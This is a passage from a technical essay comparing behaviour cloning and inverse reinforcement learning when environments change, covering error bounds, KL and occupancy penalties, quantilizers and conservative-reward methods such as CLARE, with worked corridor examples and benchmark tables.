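The bound is tight, because in some tasks the loss does grow this fast. It reaches the bound, for example, when all the errors fall on the first step, where a wrong turn ruins the whole trip. If the errors are spread evenly and each one ruins only the steps from then on, the same argument gives about half as much, or 5 instead of 10 when E is 0.001.

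Many mistakes are less serious than that. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTE, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If a wrong turn adds at most 3 steps, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds at most 3 steps in total. But E is now the error rate in the states the clone visits, and recordings of the demonstrator do not contain all of those states. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the clone drive, has the demonstrator give the right action for each state the clone reached, and retrains the clone on all the data so far.

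The quality of the demonstrator also matters. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, allow a demonstrator who chooses at random among several actions. They prove that the clone loses at most 2√E·T²R if no step has a reward above R. If the demonstrator is nearly optimal, the limit is 4E·T³R plus the demonstrator's own shortfall. Halving the part of the limit that depends on E then requires cutting E to a half instead of a quarter.

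They explain the difference with an optimal demonstrator who tosses a coin between two actions in every state. A clone that always picks one of them disagrees with the demonstrator half the time but loses nothing, because both actions must be optimal. Both guarantees are weak for long tasks, though, because neither improves on the trivial limit of TR until the error rate falls below 1/(4T²), which is one wrong action in 40,000 for a 100-step trip.

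### Later refinements

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth under common conditions. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which sums −log p(a|s) over the demonstrated actions. This is also the usual loss for training language models to predict the next token.

Their proof counts errors per trip instead of per step. Let ρ be the chance that the clone and a deterministic demonstrator disagree anywhere on a trip, and let R now be the largest possible total reward of a trip. The clone loses at most Rρ. Because their trips coincide until the first disagreement, ρ is the same whether the clone or the demonstrator drives. Recordings of the demonstrator are therefore enough to control ρ, and the bound needs no extra term for drift.

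The logarithmic loss makes ρ shrink in proportion to the number of trips n. If the engineer chooses among N candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

With a million candidates, R = 100 and a data set of 1,400 trips, the loss is at most 10 with 95 per cent confidence. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the task if every step can earn up to 1, because R then equals T, but it doesn't depend on length if the total reward has a fixed limit. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the rewards so that the total stayed comparable. The clone's loss did not rise as the tasks got longer.

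This is consistent with the older theorem. A per-step error rate of E allows ρ to be as high as TE, which gives T²E again when R equals T. Foster and colleagues bound ρ itself. Their bound requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidates and the same parameters to be used at every time step, as they are in nearly all practical systems. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. If the demonstrator randomizes, the number of trips needed for a given accuracy also grows, in the worst case, with the square of the task's length.

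Recent guarantees for IRL match these. In earlier results, the error shrank only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrated trips, even though IRL has access to the environment and cloning does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in maximum-entropy IRL, the mismatch between learned and demonstrated trips shrinks in proportion to d/n if the reward is built from d features, the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the model. Cloning achieves the same rate with a comparably simple policy built from d features.

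In the original environment, then, the better choice depends on whether the reward or the policy is easier to describe. A reward for staying on the pavement and delivering quickly is short, but it produces a different move in almost every square, which favours IRL. Cloning has the advantage if the behaviour follows a simple rule that no reward in the learner's class would produce.

### Bounds in a changed environment

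All these bounds assume that the demonstrations and the test share one environment. In a new one, the clone's regret has an additional source. Let J be the true return in the new environment, π* the best policy there and π_D the demonstrator's old policy. The regret is

[J(π*) − J(π_D)] + [J(π_D) − J(clone)]

The left bracket is the regret from outdated behaviour, which even a perfect copy would have. The right bracket is the copying error. If the old policy also waits at the barrier when the direct route closes, outdated behaviour accounts for the whole regret of 22, and more recordings from the old building would not reduce it.

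The older theorems could still bound the copying error if E were the clone's error rate in the states that π_D visits in the new environment, but an engineer can only estimate the error rate in the old environment.

The possible gap between the two rates depends on the same ratio of occupancies that made it hard to limit a planner's error, and that ratio is infinite at the new barrier. For π_D, the change in the building alone determines the ratio, whereas a planner also moves its occupancy towards whatever the inferred reward overrates.

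### Demonstrations in the wrong proportions

Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, give an example in which cloning succeeds and common IRL algorithms may fail. A task has two states, the demonstrator always chooses action 1, and the data set contains one demonstration from each state. Cloning can recover the whole policy from these two demonstrations. Linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL) and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead look for a policy whose occupancy matches the data, and from these data they would estimate that the demonstrator spends half the time in each state.

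To see how this misleads them, suppose every trip starts in state A. Action 1 stays in A 99 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to state B for good, while action 2 goes straight to B. With a discount factor of 0.9, a demonstrator who always takes action 1 spends 92 per cent of discounted time in A. A policy that takes action 2 one time in ten spends about 50 per cent there, which fits the data much better. If the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, this policy earns 45 per cent less than the demonstrator.

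This example shows that the way people collect demonstrations can distort an inferred reward. A teacher may spend more time on the difficult parts of a task, or record separate situations instead of whole trips. Cloning needs only the right action in each state, but an algorithm that compares visit counts, such as the maximum-entropy update, treats the teacher's emphasis as part of the behaviour. The example keeps the environment fixed, so it does not show that copying is safer under new dynamics.

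Doko and colleagues found the same problem on a 40-by-40 grid. LPAL and GAIL did not reliably improve with more data when a random policy selected the states and the expert supplied the action for each. LPAL performed very well when given recordings of the expert's own trips instead.

In another example from the paper, matching occupancies works better than cloning. From the starting state, action 1 leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and action 2 leads permanently to one with −1 per step. All the demonstrations come from the good state, so a clone has no example of what to do at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two choices are worth 9 and −9, and a clone that chooses at random averages 0. An algorithm such as LPAL, which is given where each action leads, can infer that the demonstrator must have taken action 1 to reach the good state.

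### When each method fails worse

A planner can use the dynamics in the same way to find new routes and recover from mistakes. After slipping on ice, it computes a route from wherever it has landed, while a clone needs to have already learned what to do there. How useful this is depends on whether the old behaviour still works and how likely the inferred reward is to contain a serious error.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a probability q that X is a stairwell worth −100, and that otherwise the inferred value of 4 is right. A planner that maximizes the inferred reward without allowing for this risk goes through X, with an average return of 8 − 104q. While the direct route is open, the clone gets 6, so planning is better on average only if q is below 2 per cent. Once the route closes, the clone gets −20, and planning is better on average for any q up to 27 per cent. An engineer who puts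 the risk at 10 per cent should prefer the clone before the closure and the planner after it, unless a single fall is unacceptable.

Copying the policy does more damage than planning with the inferred reward when the change blocks the demonstrated route or puts a hazard on it, provided the demonstrations constrain the reward well enough for a planner to choose an alternative. Copying is also riskier in long tasks with irreversible mistakes and on machines that cannot safely stop. Planning does more damage when the old behaviour still works and the change makes it easy to reach places where the demonstrations barely constrain the reward, especially if one of those places could be much worse than getting stuck.

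## Keeping the plan close to demonstrated behaviour

A support constraint is a limit or penalty that keeps the planner near what the demonstrator did while it searches for a high inferred return. The engineer decides how closely the robot must follow the demonstrator, anywhere from copying them to planning freely with the inferred reward.

### The penalized objective

The usual method subtracts a penalty from the inferred return:

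maximize (inferred return of π) − α × D(π, data)

D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the policy π matches the behaviour in the data and grows as the two differ. When the weight α is zero, the robot plans without restriction, and as α grows, it approaches a clone.

A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the robot's action probabilities and the clone's. For a single decision, with p(a) as the clone's probability of action a,

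KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/p(a)]

If the clone takes an action one time in 1,000 and the robot takes it every time, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

This version has an exact solution. Let Q(a) be the estimated return of action a, so that the robot maximizes

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α KL(π‖p)

Now define a candidate policy π*(a) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α log[π*(a)/p(a)] + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

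α log Z − α KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. π* is the cloned probability times exp(estimated return / weight). In a longer task, the same formula applies in each state, where Q(s, a) includes the penalties the robot expects to incur later.

In the corridor with the new door, the inferred return is 8 through X and 6 on the direct route, while the true loss from going through X is 102. If the route is a single decision and the clone enters X with probability 0.001, the robot's odds of entering X are 0.001/0.999 × exp(2/α), where α is the weight. With a weight of 1, the exponential is 7.4, so the robot enters X on about 0.7 per cent of trips and the expected loss is about 0.75. Reducing the weight to 0.2 raises the exponential to about 22,000, the share of trips through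 X to about 96 per cent, and the expected loss to about 98.

The change is abrupt because entering X on every trip incurs a penalty of 6.9α and adds 2 to the inferred return. The robot enters X on more than half its trips once the weight α drops below about 0.29. This calculation doesn't include the stairwell's true value of −100, so an engineer who doesn't know how wrong the reward might be has little basis for choosing the weight. A high weight can also forfeit real reward. If X were harmless and really worth 4, a robot with a weight of 1 would collect on average only 0.015 of the extra 2 available.

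The result also depends on the cloned network's probabilities for rare actions, which a few hundred trips are not enough to estimate precisely. If the network gave X a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.001, the robot would go into the stairwell on 28 per cent of trips at a weight of 1.

### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

The KL penalty above compares actions one state at a time. Over a long task, a policy can differ little from the clone in every state and still visit very different states. According to *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a difference of ε in the actions becomes, in the worst case, a difference of ε/(1 − γ) in the states visited. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 1 per cent difference in actions could therefore change the visited states completely.

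*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a policy that gives insulin in a simulator of diabetes treatment and optimizes a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. The optimized policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the policy it started from, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

They propose penalizing differences in occupancy instead. Their theory concerns a proxy reward, which can be inferred or written by hand, and a base policy such as a clone. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits, and let σ be each reward's standard deviation there. For any policy that never leaves the base policy's support, they prove that

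(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are increases in average discounted reward per step over the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_base under the new policy, minus 1, where μ is the occupancy of a state-action pair. The same ratio limits how far a planner can magnify a small fitting error. If the bracket is positive, the true return must have improved. The theorem suggests a weight of σ_proxy√(1 − r²) on the square root of χ², so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

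Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, which includes KL, can give this kind of guarantee. Their counterexample has four states, and the proxy agrees with the true reward in two of them. The other two can be pictured as a room with a true reward of +1 and a yard with a true reward of −1, and the proxy reverses these rewards. At each step in the room, the base policy has a 1 per cent chance of moving to the yard, and it never returns.

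With a discount factor of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.8, a new policy that leaves the room with a probability of 2 per cent instead raises the robot's time in the yard from 5 to 6.7 per cent. The proxy reward rises by 0.033 per step and the true reward falls by the same amount. The average KL penalty on actions is only 0.00013, so its weight would have to exceed 250 to outweigh the proxy gain. At the weight the theorem suggests, the occupancy penalty is 0.063, which is more than the proxy gain, so the robot keeps to the old rate. As the discount factor approaches 1, the action penalty shrinks towards zero while the proxy gain does not.

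They also prefer χ² to KL, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two policies. In the corridor, a robot that always enters X has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the clone, while the square root of χ² is 31.6. At a weight of 0.2, the KL penalty is 1.4, less than the robot's expected gain of 2. The χ² penalty is 6.3, so the robot keeps to the clone's rate of one trip in 1,000.

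An occupancy penalty is harder to compute, because occupancy depends on everything the policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's, estimate the ratio from its output, and subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. They compared the methods in five environments. The table gives median true returns over five runs for four of them, and higher is better:

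| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

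Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every task. Both penalties prevented this, but only the occupancy penalty improved much on the base policy in the glucose and pandemic tasks. These figures somewhat overstate how well both penalties work, because each comes from the weight that gave the best true return. An engineer without the true reward could not have picked that weight or calculated r. Occupancy and χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights, which matters more in practice.

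In the fifth environment, a language model gives a single answer to each prompt. The whole answer counts as one action, so action and occupancy penalties are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

### Paying the robot to stay on familiar ground

Some imitation methods drop the inferred return and reward the robot only for staying close to the demonstrations. The simplest, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), puts the demonstrations and the robot's own experience into one data set, gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined data.

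Two other methods replace the 1 and 0 with a graded score. Random expert distillation takes a neural network with fixed random parameters and trains a second network to match its outputs on the demonstrated state-action pairs. The second network predicts well near the demonstrations and usually badly elsewhere, so the method gives a high reward where the prediction error is small. Disagreement-regularized imitation learning trains several clones on the same demonstrations and penalizes the robot where their predictions differ. The clones tend to agree in states the data cover, because they were trained to predict the same actions there.

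Unlike a behavioural clone, a robot trained this way has an incentive to return to the demonstrated path after a mistake, because the reward is there. But the reward should depend on actions as well as states. If every familiar cell gave a reward of 1 per step regardless of the action, a robot with a 20-step limit could collect 20 by staying in the corridor, but only 4 by going straight to the goal. If only the forward step in each cell is rewarded, standing still earns nothing.

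A reward for familiarity also doesn't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar places from safe ones. Suppose builders close the direct route, and both the 6-step route through X and the safe 8-step route rejoin the old path for the last step. SQIL rewards only that last step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth 0.59 through X and 0.48 by the safe route, so the robot takes the stairwell. A graded score might separate the two routes, but only by how much each resembles the old corridor. Several clones that have learned to go forward in every corridor cell may also all select forward in a cell that none of them has seen.

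### Pessimism inside the training loop

Wu and colleagues instead use closeness to the data to make IRL faster. Their example is a tree of choices in which the expert always goes left and only the leftmost leaf has a true reward. Early in training, the inferred reward may also put +1 on some random leaf. An ordinary learner has to search the whole tree to find it, which means about a million leaves if the tree has 20 levels of choices. This search doesn't help the learner imitate an expert who never goes right.

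Hybrid IRL replaces the loop's reinforcement learning step with offline reinforcement learning. Offline algorithms learn from a fixed data set and assign low estimated returns to actions missing from it. In the tree, an offline algorithm gives "right" a very low value without trying it. The policy then acts in the environment, its trips are added to the demonstrations in the data set, and the reward update compares the trips with the demonstrations as usual. The added trips let the policy learn to recover from its own mistakes.

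Wu and colleagues tested the loop with four offline algorithms on four simulated robots, counting the rounds of training the policy needed to hold 90 per cent of the expert's return. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the pessimistic loop needed fewer rounds than a standard loop that also had the demonstrations in its data. When both loops used conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic one cut the count from 148 to 99 on the Hopper, from 92 to 48 on the HalfCheetah, from 597 to 107 on the Walker and from 113 to 52 on the Ant. In a maze where the Ant has to find a distant target, the pessimistic loop reached 97 per cent of the expert's return, compared with 74 per cent for cloning and 21 per cent for the standard loop.

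In another test, the simulator replaced 1 per cent of the HalfCheetah's actions with random ones. The pessimistic loop reached 107 per cent of the expert's return, the standard loop 100 per cent and cloning 78 per cent. Since the standard loop did nearly as well as the pessimistic one, most of the advantage over cloning comes from practice in the noisy environment, which both loops had.

These results concern training speed in the environment where the policy will work. Wu and colleagues did not freeze the rewards and test them in other environments. Such a test may well go badly, because a pessimistic policy visits fewer unfamiliar places during training, so more false peaks may survive in the final reward, as they did in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid. An engineer who learns a reward this way would probably need to keep the policy close to the data when reusing that reward.

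Wu and colleagues note that pessimism may be the wrong approach when the learner cannot do what the expert did, because the learner may then have to reach the same goal by a different path. This limit applies directly to changed environments.

### Choosing among the clone's proposals

The robot can also stay near the data by planning only over actions that an imitation policy suggests. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, call their version IMPLANT. They first train a policy, a reward and a value function with GAIL, which, like AIRL, gets its reward from a classifier. Most users of GAIL then throw the classifier away. IMPLANT keeps it and, at every step,

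1. samples a number of candidate actions from the policy,
2. simulates each one, following the policy for a fixed number of steps afterwards,
3. adds up the inferred rewards along the way and the estimated value of the final state, and
4. takes the candidate with the highest total.

Sampling limits how much the planner can raise the probability of a rare action. If the policy enters X with probability 0.001, a set of 20 proposals includes X about 2 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of about 2. With 1,000 proposals, the robot enters X on 63 per cent of trips. The number of proposals therefore controls how closely the plan follows the policy, as the weight does in the penalized objective.

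Qi and colleagues used four expert trips per robot, with 20 proposals and 50 simulated steps on the Hopper and Walker, and 2 proposals and 10 steps on the HalfCheetah. For one test they added a signal to the robot's observations that switched on during training whenever it was doing well. They then held the signal at zero in the test. The table gives average true returns:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
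|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, unchanged test | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
| IMPLANT, unchanged test | 3,633 | 5,240 | 4,403 |
| Same reward, random proposals, unchanged test | 319 | −284 | 2 |
| GAIL policy, signal removed | 1,733 | 2,492 | 2,628 |
| IMPLANT, signal removed | 3,642 | 5,465 | 4,527 |

Planning with the inferred reward recovered almost all of the performance lost to the missing signal. IMPLANT also helped when random noise slightly disturbed the robot's movements, but under heavy noise on the Hopper it did no better than GAIL.

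The third row may not show that an inferred reward is dangerous without a clone to restrain it, because this planner would probably fail with the true reward as well. A handful of random proposals, followed by random movements, will rarely include anything that resembles walking. The test does show that the reward alone was not enough for a weak planner. IMPLANT also simulated the training environment even when the test environment differed. These experiments therefore measure robustness to disturbances the planner doesn't know about, whereas the robot in the corridor knows about the new door and plans to use it.

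### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits in advance how much a planner can raise the probability of any option. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the idea. A designer starts with a base distribution over options, such as how likely a person is to choose each one. The quantilizer ranks the options by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the probability and samples from that fraction. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-ranked option in the base distribution.

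The bound takes one line. Discarding all but a fraction q of the probability and rescaling the rest multiplies an option's probability by at most 1/q. If option a does harm c(a), which is never negative, then

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

Sampling from the top tenth thus multiplies expected harm by at most ten, whatever the harm is and however inaccurately the ranking reflects it. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

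In the corridor, X ranks first and has a base probability of 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 enters X on 1 per cent of trips, for an expected loss of about 1. With q = 0.01 the loss is about 10, and with q = 0.001 the robot always enters X. These figures do not depend on how much the inferred reward overrates X, but those for the KL solution do. If IRL had inferred 5.9 for X instead of 4, which also fits the demonstrations, a robot with a KL weight of 1 would enter X on 4.7 per cent of trips instead of 0.7 per cent, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still enter it on 1 per cent.

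Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this guarantee holds. The estimated values must never be too low, or must be too low by at most a known amount. If they are never too low and the average overestimate under the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's true return is at least its estimated return minus k/q. X is overrated by 104, so k is 0.104, and with q = 0.1 the bound is 6.02 − 1.04 = 4.98, which is exactly the quantilizer's true return.

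If the estimates can also be far too low, the guarantee no longer holds. A large hidden harm in one option and a large hidden benefit in another can then cancel in the demonstrator's average, and a robot that favours the first option gets only the harm. Carey shows that plain imitation is then the only strategy with any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by cloning only the demonstrations that scored best on a faulty reward. In one task, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including Video Pinball, the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization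 outperforms baselines on these tasks is therefore overstated.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a plan with many steps has a similar problem. Suppose the inferred reward overrates the courtyard, which lies behind three wrong turns. The operator takes each wrong turn with a probability of 0.05, and so reaches the courtyard on 0.0125 per cent of trips. A robot that samples from the top tenth at every junction takes each wrong turn half the time and reaches the courtyard on 12.5 per cent of trips, 1,000 times as often as the operator. If the robot instead ranks whole trips and samples once from the top tenth, it reaches the courtyard at most ten times as often as the operator.

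*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, extends quantilization to policies. It replaces the unknown harm with an unknown penalty in the reward and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. With ordinary discounting, the policy can use the same rule at every time step. Quantilizing a policy is therefore not much harder in principle than optimizing one.

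### When the old behaviour no longer works

All these methods assume that the demonstrated behaviour is available and reasonably safe. The three changed versions of the corridor test that assumption. In the first, the only change is the new door to X. In the second, the direct route has a stairwell and X is sealed off. The inferred reward of −5 for a stairwell lowers the direct route's inferred return to 1, compared with 2 for the safe route. In the third, the direct route is closed and the door to X is open. The return is −20 for waiting at the barrier and 2 for the safe route, while the inferred return for X is 8.

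Assume that the clone sees only its position and gives each unusual route a probability of 0.001. With the KL penalty, the average regret is

| Weight α | New door to X | Stairwell on the direct route | Direct route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.1 | 96 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 96 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 96 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 84 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 4 | 98 |
| Unrestricted planner | 102 | 0 | 98 |

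No penalty weight works well in both of the first two buildings. The robot avoids X on most trips only if the weight is above 0.29, and it avoids the new stairwell on most trips only if the weight is below 0.14. At 0.2, it usually falls in both buildings. In the second building, the inferred reward was good enough to find the safe route, but the penalty stopped the robot from taking it.

The last column shows that a weight of 1, which kept the robot out of X while the direct route was open, no longer does so once that route closes. The robot then enters X on more than 99 per cent of trips. The penalty had worked because a familiar route was nearly as good as going through X. With that route closed, every way to the goal is unfamiliar, and the penalty is the same for X and the safe route. The robot's choice therefore depends on the inferred reward, which is higher for the stairwell.

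Penalizing occupancy changes how the robot fails in the third building. Every route to the goal there crosses cells with a recorded occupancy of zero, so the χ² divergence is infinite for all of them. If the penalty compares only states, it stays finite for a robot that waits at the barrier, because the cells in front of the barrier are in the data. The robot therefore waits, however small the penalty's weight. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot show an improvement that requires state-action pairs the base policy never visits. A real classifier would return a large but finite ratio for the new cells, and which route it penalized less would depend on how the network generalizes.

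The quantilizer's bound still holds after all three changes, provided its right-hand side uses the harm the old behaviour does in the new building. In the second building, the clone falls on nearly every trip, so the bound allows up to ten times a loss of 96, which is no protection. In the third building, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 waits at the barrier on 98 per cent of trips.

After such a change, these methods need a better policy to stay close to. Suppose the operator demonstrates the safe route in the third building, and the new clone follows it on 999 trips in 1,000 and enters X on the other. With a weight of 2, the robot enters X on 2 per cent of trips, compared with 95 per cent when it uses the old clone and the same weight.

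## Lowering the reward where demonstrations are missing

An engineer can also let the planner depart from the old behaviour but lower the reward wherever the demonstrations contain little information. The result is called a conservative reward. This can work because, by the regret bound derived earlier, if the inferred reward never exceeds the true one, the planner can lose only by undervaluing the best route. The methods below differ mainly in how they detect missing information.

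### Subtracting the disagreement of several models

The simplest method trains several reward models on the same demonstrations, each from different random initial parameters, and plans with

r(s) = (mean of the estimates) − k × (their standard deviation)

In the corridor with the new door, the robot enters X if the inferred value of X is above 2. Suppose five models estimate that value at 4, −3, 5, −6 and 0. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 4.1, so with k = 1 the planner subtracts 4.1 from the mean, uses −4.1, and takes the direct route. It would also have taken the direct route using the mean alone. If the estimates were 5.5, 3, 5, −1 and 4, the mean of 3.3 would send the robot into the stairwell, but subtracting the standard deviation of 2.3 leaves 1.0, so the robot stays out.

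Now suppose the estimates are 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 and 4. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the planner uses about 3.7 and enters X. The estimates are close together, but each is wrong by more than 100. The models learned from the same demonstrations and may extrapolate in the same way. In the extreme case, each model is a reward table that starts at zero, so they all give an unseen flower bed exactly zero. The standard deviation is then zero, and no value of k lowers the reward. The standard deviation measures how much an estimate depends on chance details of training, which are only one source of error.

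The earlier example of a building with 100 detours shows how much shared errors matter. The table gives the chance that the planner leaves the direct route, with k = 1 and the same size of error in each model as before, for different shares of the error variance that all five models have in common:

| Shared part of the error variance | One model | Mean of five | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
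| None | 90% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Half | 90% | 39% | 6% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Subtracting the models' disagreement from their average reward helps most when the models share some of their errors but not all. If the errors are independent, averaging is enough, as it was in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid. If the models share all their errors, neither averaging nor subtracting the disagreement helps.

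### How CLARE builds a conservative reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, make the reward conservative while they fit it. Their learner has a fixed data set and cannot act in the environment. The data contain state-action pairs from an expert and, usually, further pairs from a less skilled policy, without rewards. The method has five steps:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keep the five that predict best on data held back from training. Each network also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction.
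2. Find the largest of these uncertainties for each recorded pair, and trust the pair if it is below a threshold u.
3. Give each pair a weight that depends on whether it is trusted and whether it came from the expert.
4. Raise the reward on the weighted data and lower it on trips that the current policy takes in the learned dynamics model.
5. Improve the policy in that model under the new reward, then return to step 4.

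CLARE moves weight from untrusted expert pairs to trusted pairs, whether or not those came from the expert. Suppose the data contain 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 pairs from another policy, and the learner classes 4,000 of the expert pairs and 3,000 of the others as trusted. Each expert pair starts with 1/5,000 of the total weight, and the other pairs start with none. CLARE divides the weight of the 1,000 untrusted expert pairs equally among the 7,000 trusted pairs. A trusted expert pair then has eight times the weight of a trusted pair from the other policy, and expert pairs have 91 per cent of the total weight.

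Let m(s, a) be the resulting weighted frequency of each pair in the data, and let ρ(s, a) be the policy's occupancy in the learned model. With these weights, the loss in step 4 becomes

L(r) = Σ [ρ(s, a) − m(s, a)] r(s, a) + (penalty on large rewards)

If the penalty is the same multiple of r² for every pair, the reward that minimizes L is proportional to m − ρ. It is positive for pairs the policy visits less often than they appear in the weighted data, and negative for pairs it visits more often. Substituting this reward into L leaves a negative multiple of Σ(ρ − m)², which the policy maximizes by bringing ρ close to m. The paper's theorem generalizes this result. Apart from the entropy bonus, CLARE finds the policy whose occupancy in the learned model is closest to a mixture of the expert's occupancy and that of the whole data set. The form of the reward penalty determines how distance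 is measured.

A second theorem justifies the weights by bounding how far the policy's true return falls short of the expert's. The bound is the sum of the dynamics model's error along the policy's route, the distance between the policy's occupancy and the expert data, and the sampling error in those data. Avoiding a pair that the expert visits increases the distance from the expert, so it lowers the bound only if the dynamics model is sufficiently more accurate elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model's error at that pair has to exceed its error elsewhere by about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Computing the ideal weights requires the true model error, so the practical version instead uses the networks' own uncertainty and a threshold that the engineer chooses.

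Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL also lowers the reward on simulated trips, and CLARE reduces to it when the extra weights are zero, as Yue and colleagues note. The correction applies only to places that simulated trips reach. In the experiments, the trips start from recorded states and last five steps. If X is more than five steps from every recorded state in the old building, no trip enters it and the loss never lowers its reward directly. Simulated trips also can't use the door that the builder will install later, because the learned model doesn't contain it.

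### The CLARE benchmark

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with 10,000 recorded pairs per task. The pairs came either from an expert alone or half from an expert and half from a medium or random policy. The naive method in the table puts COMBO, an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm, inside the maximum-entropy loop. IQ-Learn is another offline IRL method. The figures are average true returns over seven runs:

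| Data | Robot | CLARE | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Naive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Walker | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,445 | 23 |
| Expert | Hopper | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 | 35 |
| Expert | Ant | 3,940 | 1,798 | 375 | 48 |
| Expert | HalfCheetah | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 | 0 |
| Expert and medium | Walker | 3,613 | 1,674 | 1,677 | 20 |
| Expert and medium | Hopper | 2,135 | 947 | 2,050 | 28 |
| Expert and medium | Ant | 3,879 | 2,146 | 222 | −33 |
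| Expert and medium | HalfCheetah | 4,889 | 2,375 | 2,958 | 0 |
| Expert and random | Walker | 2,874 | 18 | 257 | −525 |
| Expert and random | Hopper | 1,892 | 110 | 524 | 1 |
| Expert and random | Ant | 1,960 | −428 | −247 | 114 |
| Expert and random | HalfCheetah | 1,114 | −87 | 124 | −11 |

CLARE scored highest in 11 of the 12 cases, in a comparison that includes two methods the table leaves out. With only expert data, it nearly matched the expert on the Walker but reached less than half of the expert's return on the HalfCheetah.

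The naive method beat cloning only on the Ant and the HalfCheetah with random data. Its scores there were still close to zero, so it won mainly because cloning did badly. The cloned policy had probably learned to imitate both the random policy and the expert.

Extra data helped when it came from a reasonably good policy. With 5,000 expert pairs alone, CLARE scored 1,714 on HalfCheetah. Adding 5,000 pairs from the medium policy raised the score to 4,889, almost as much as adding 5,000 more expert pairs did. Adding random pairs instead lowered it to 1,114.

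A smaller threshold u makes CLARE trust fewer pairs, but this added caution did not always help. Of the three thresholds in the main comparison, the middle one gave the best score in nine cases, and the most cautious one did best in the other three. On the Ant with expert data, the most cautious setting scored 2,747 and the middle one 3,926. Yue and colleagues chose the threshold for each task by its score, which an engineer without the true reward could not do.

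The method also uses a KL penalty as a support constraint, so its scores reflect both that constraint and the conservative reward. It scored worse in a separate test without the extra weights, which suggests that the weights themselves help.

The training and test dynamics were the same throughout. In one further test, a policy trained on the learned reward in the simulator performed well, and more stably than one trained on the true reward, but the same simulator had produced the data. The paper's introduction describes the problem as a reward that misguides an agent in unseen environments, but the experiments don't include an unseen environment.

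### Subtracting a statistical bonus

Reward Learning with Pessimism, an algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, lowers the reward by an amount that depends on how often each action appears in the data. It builds on a formula for feasible rewards. Choose any value V(s) for each state and any non-negative loss A(s, a) for each action that the expert never takes, and set

r(s, a) = V(s) − (expected V of the next state) − A(s, a)

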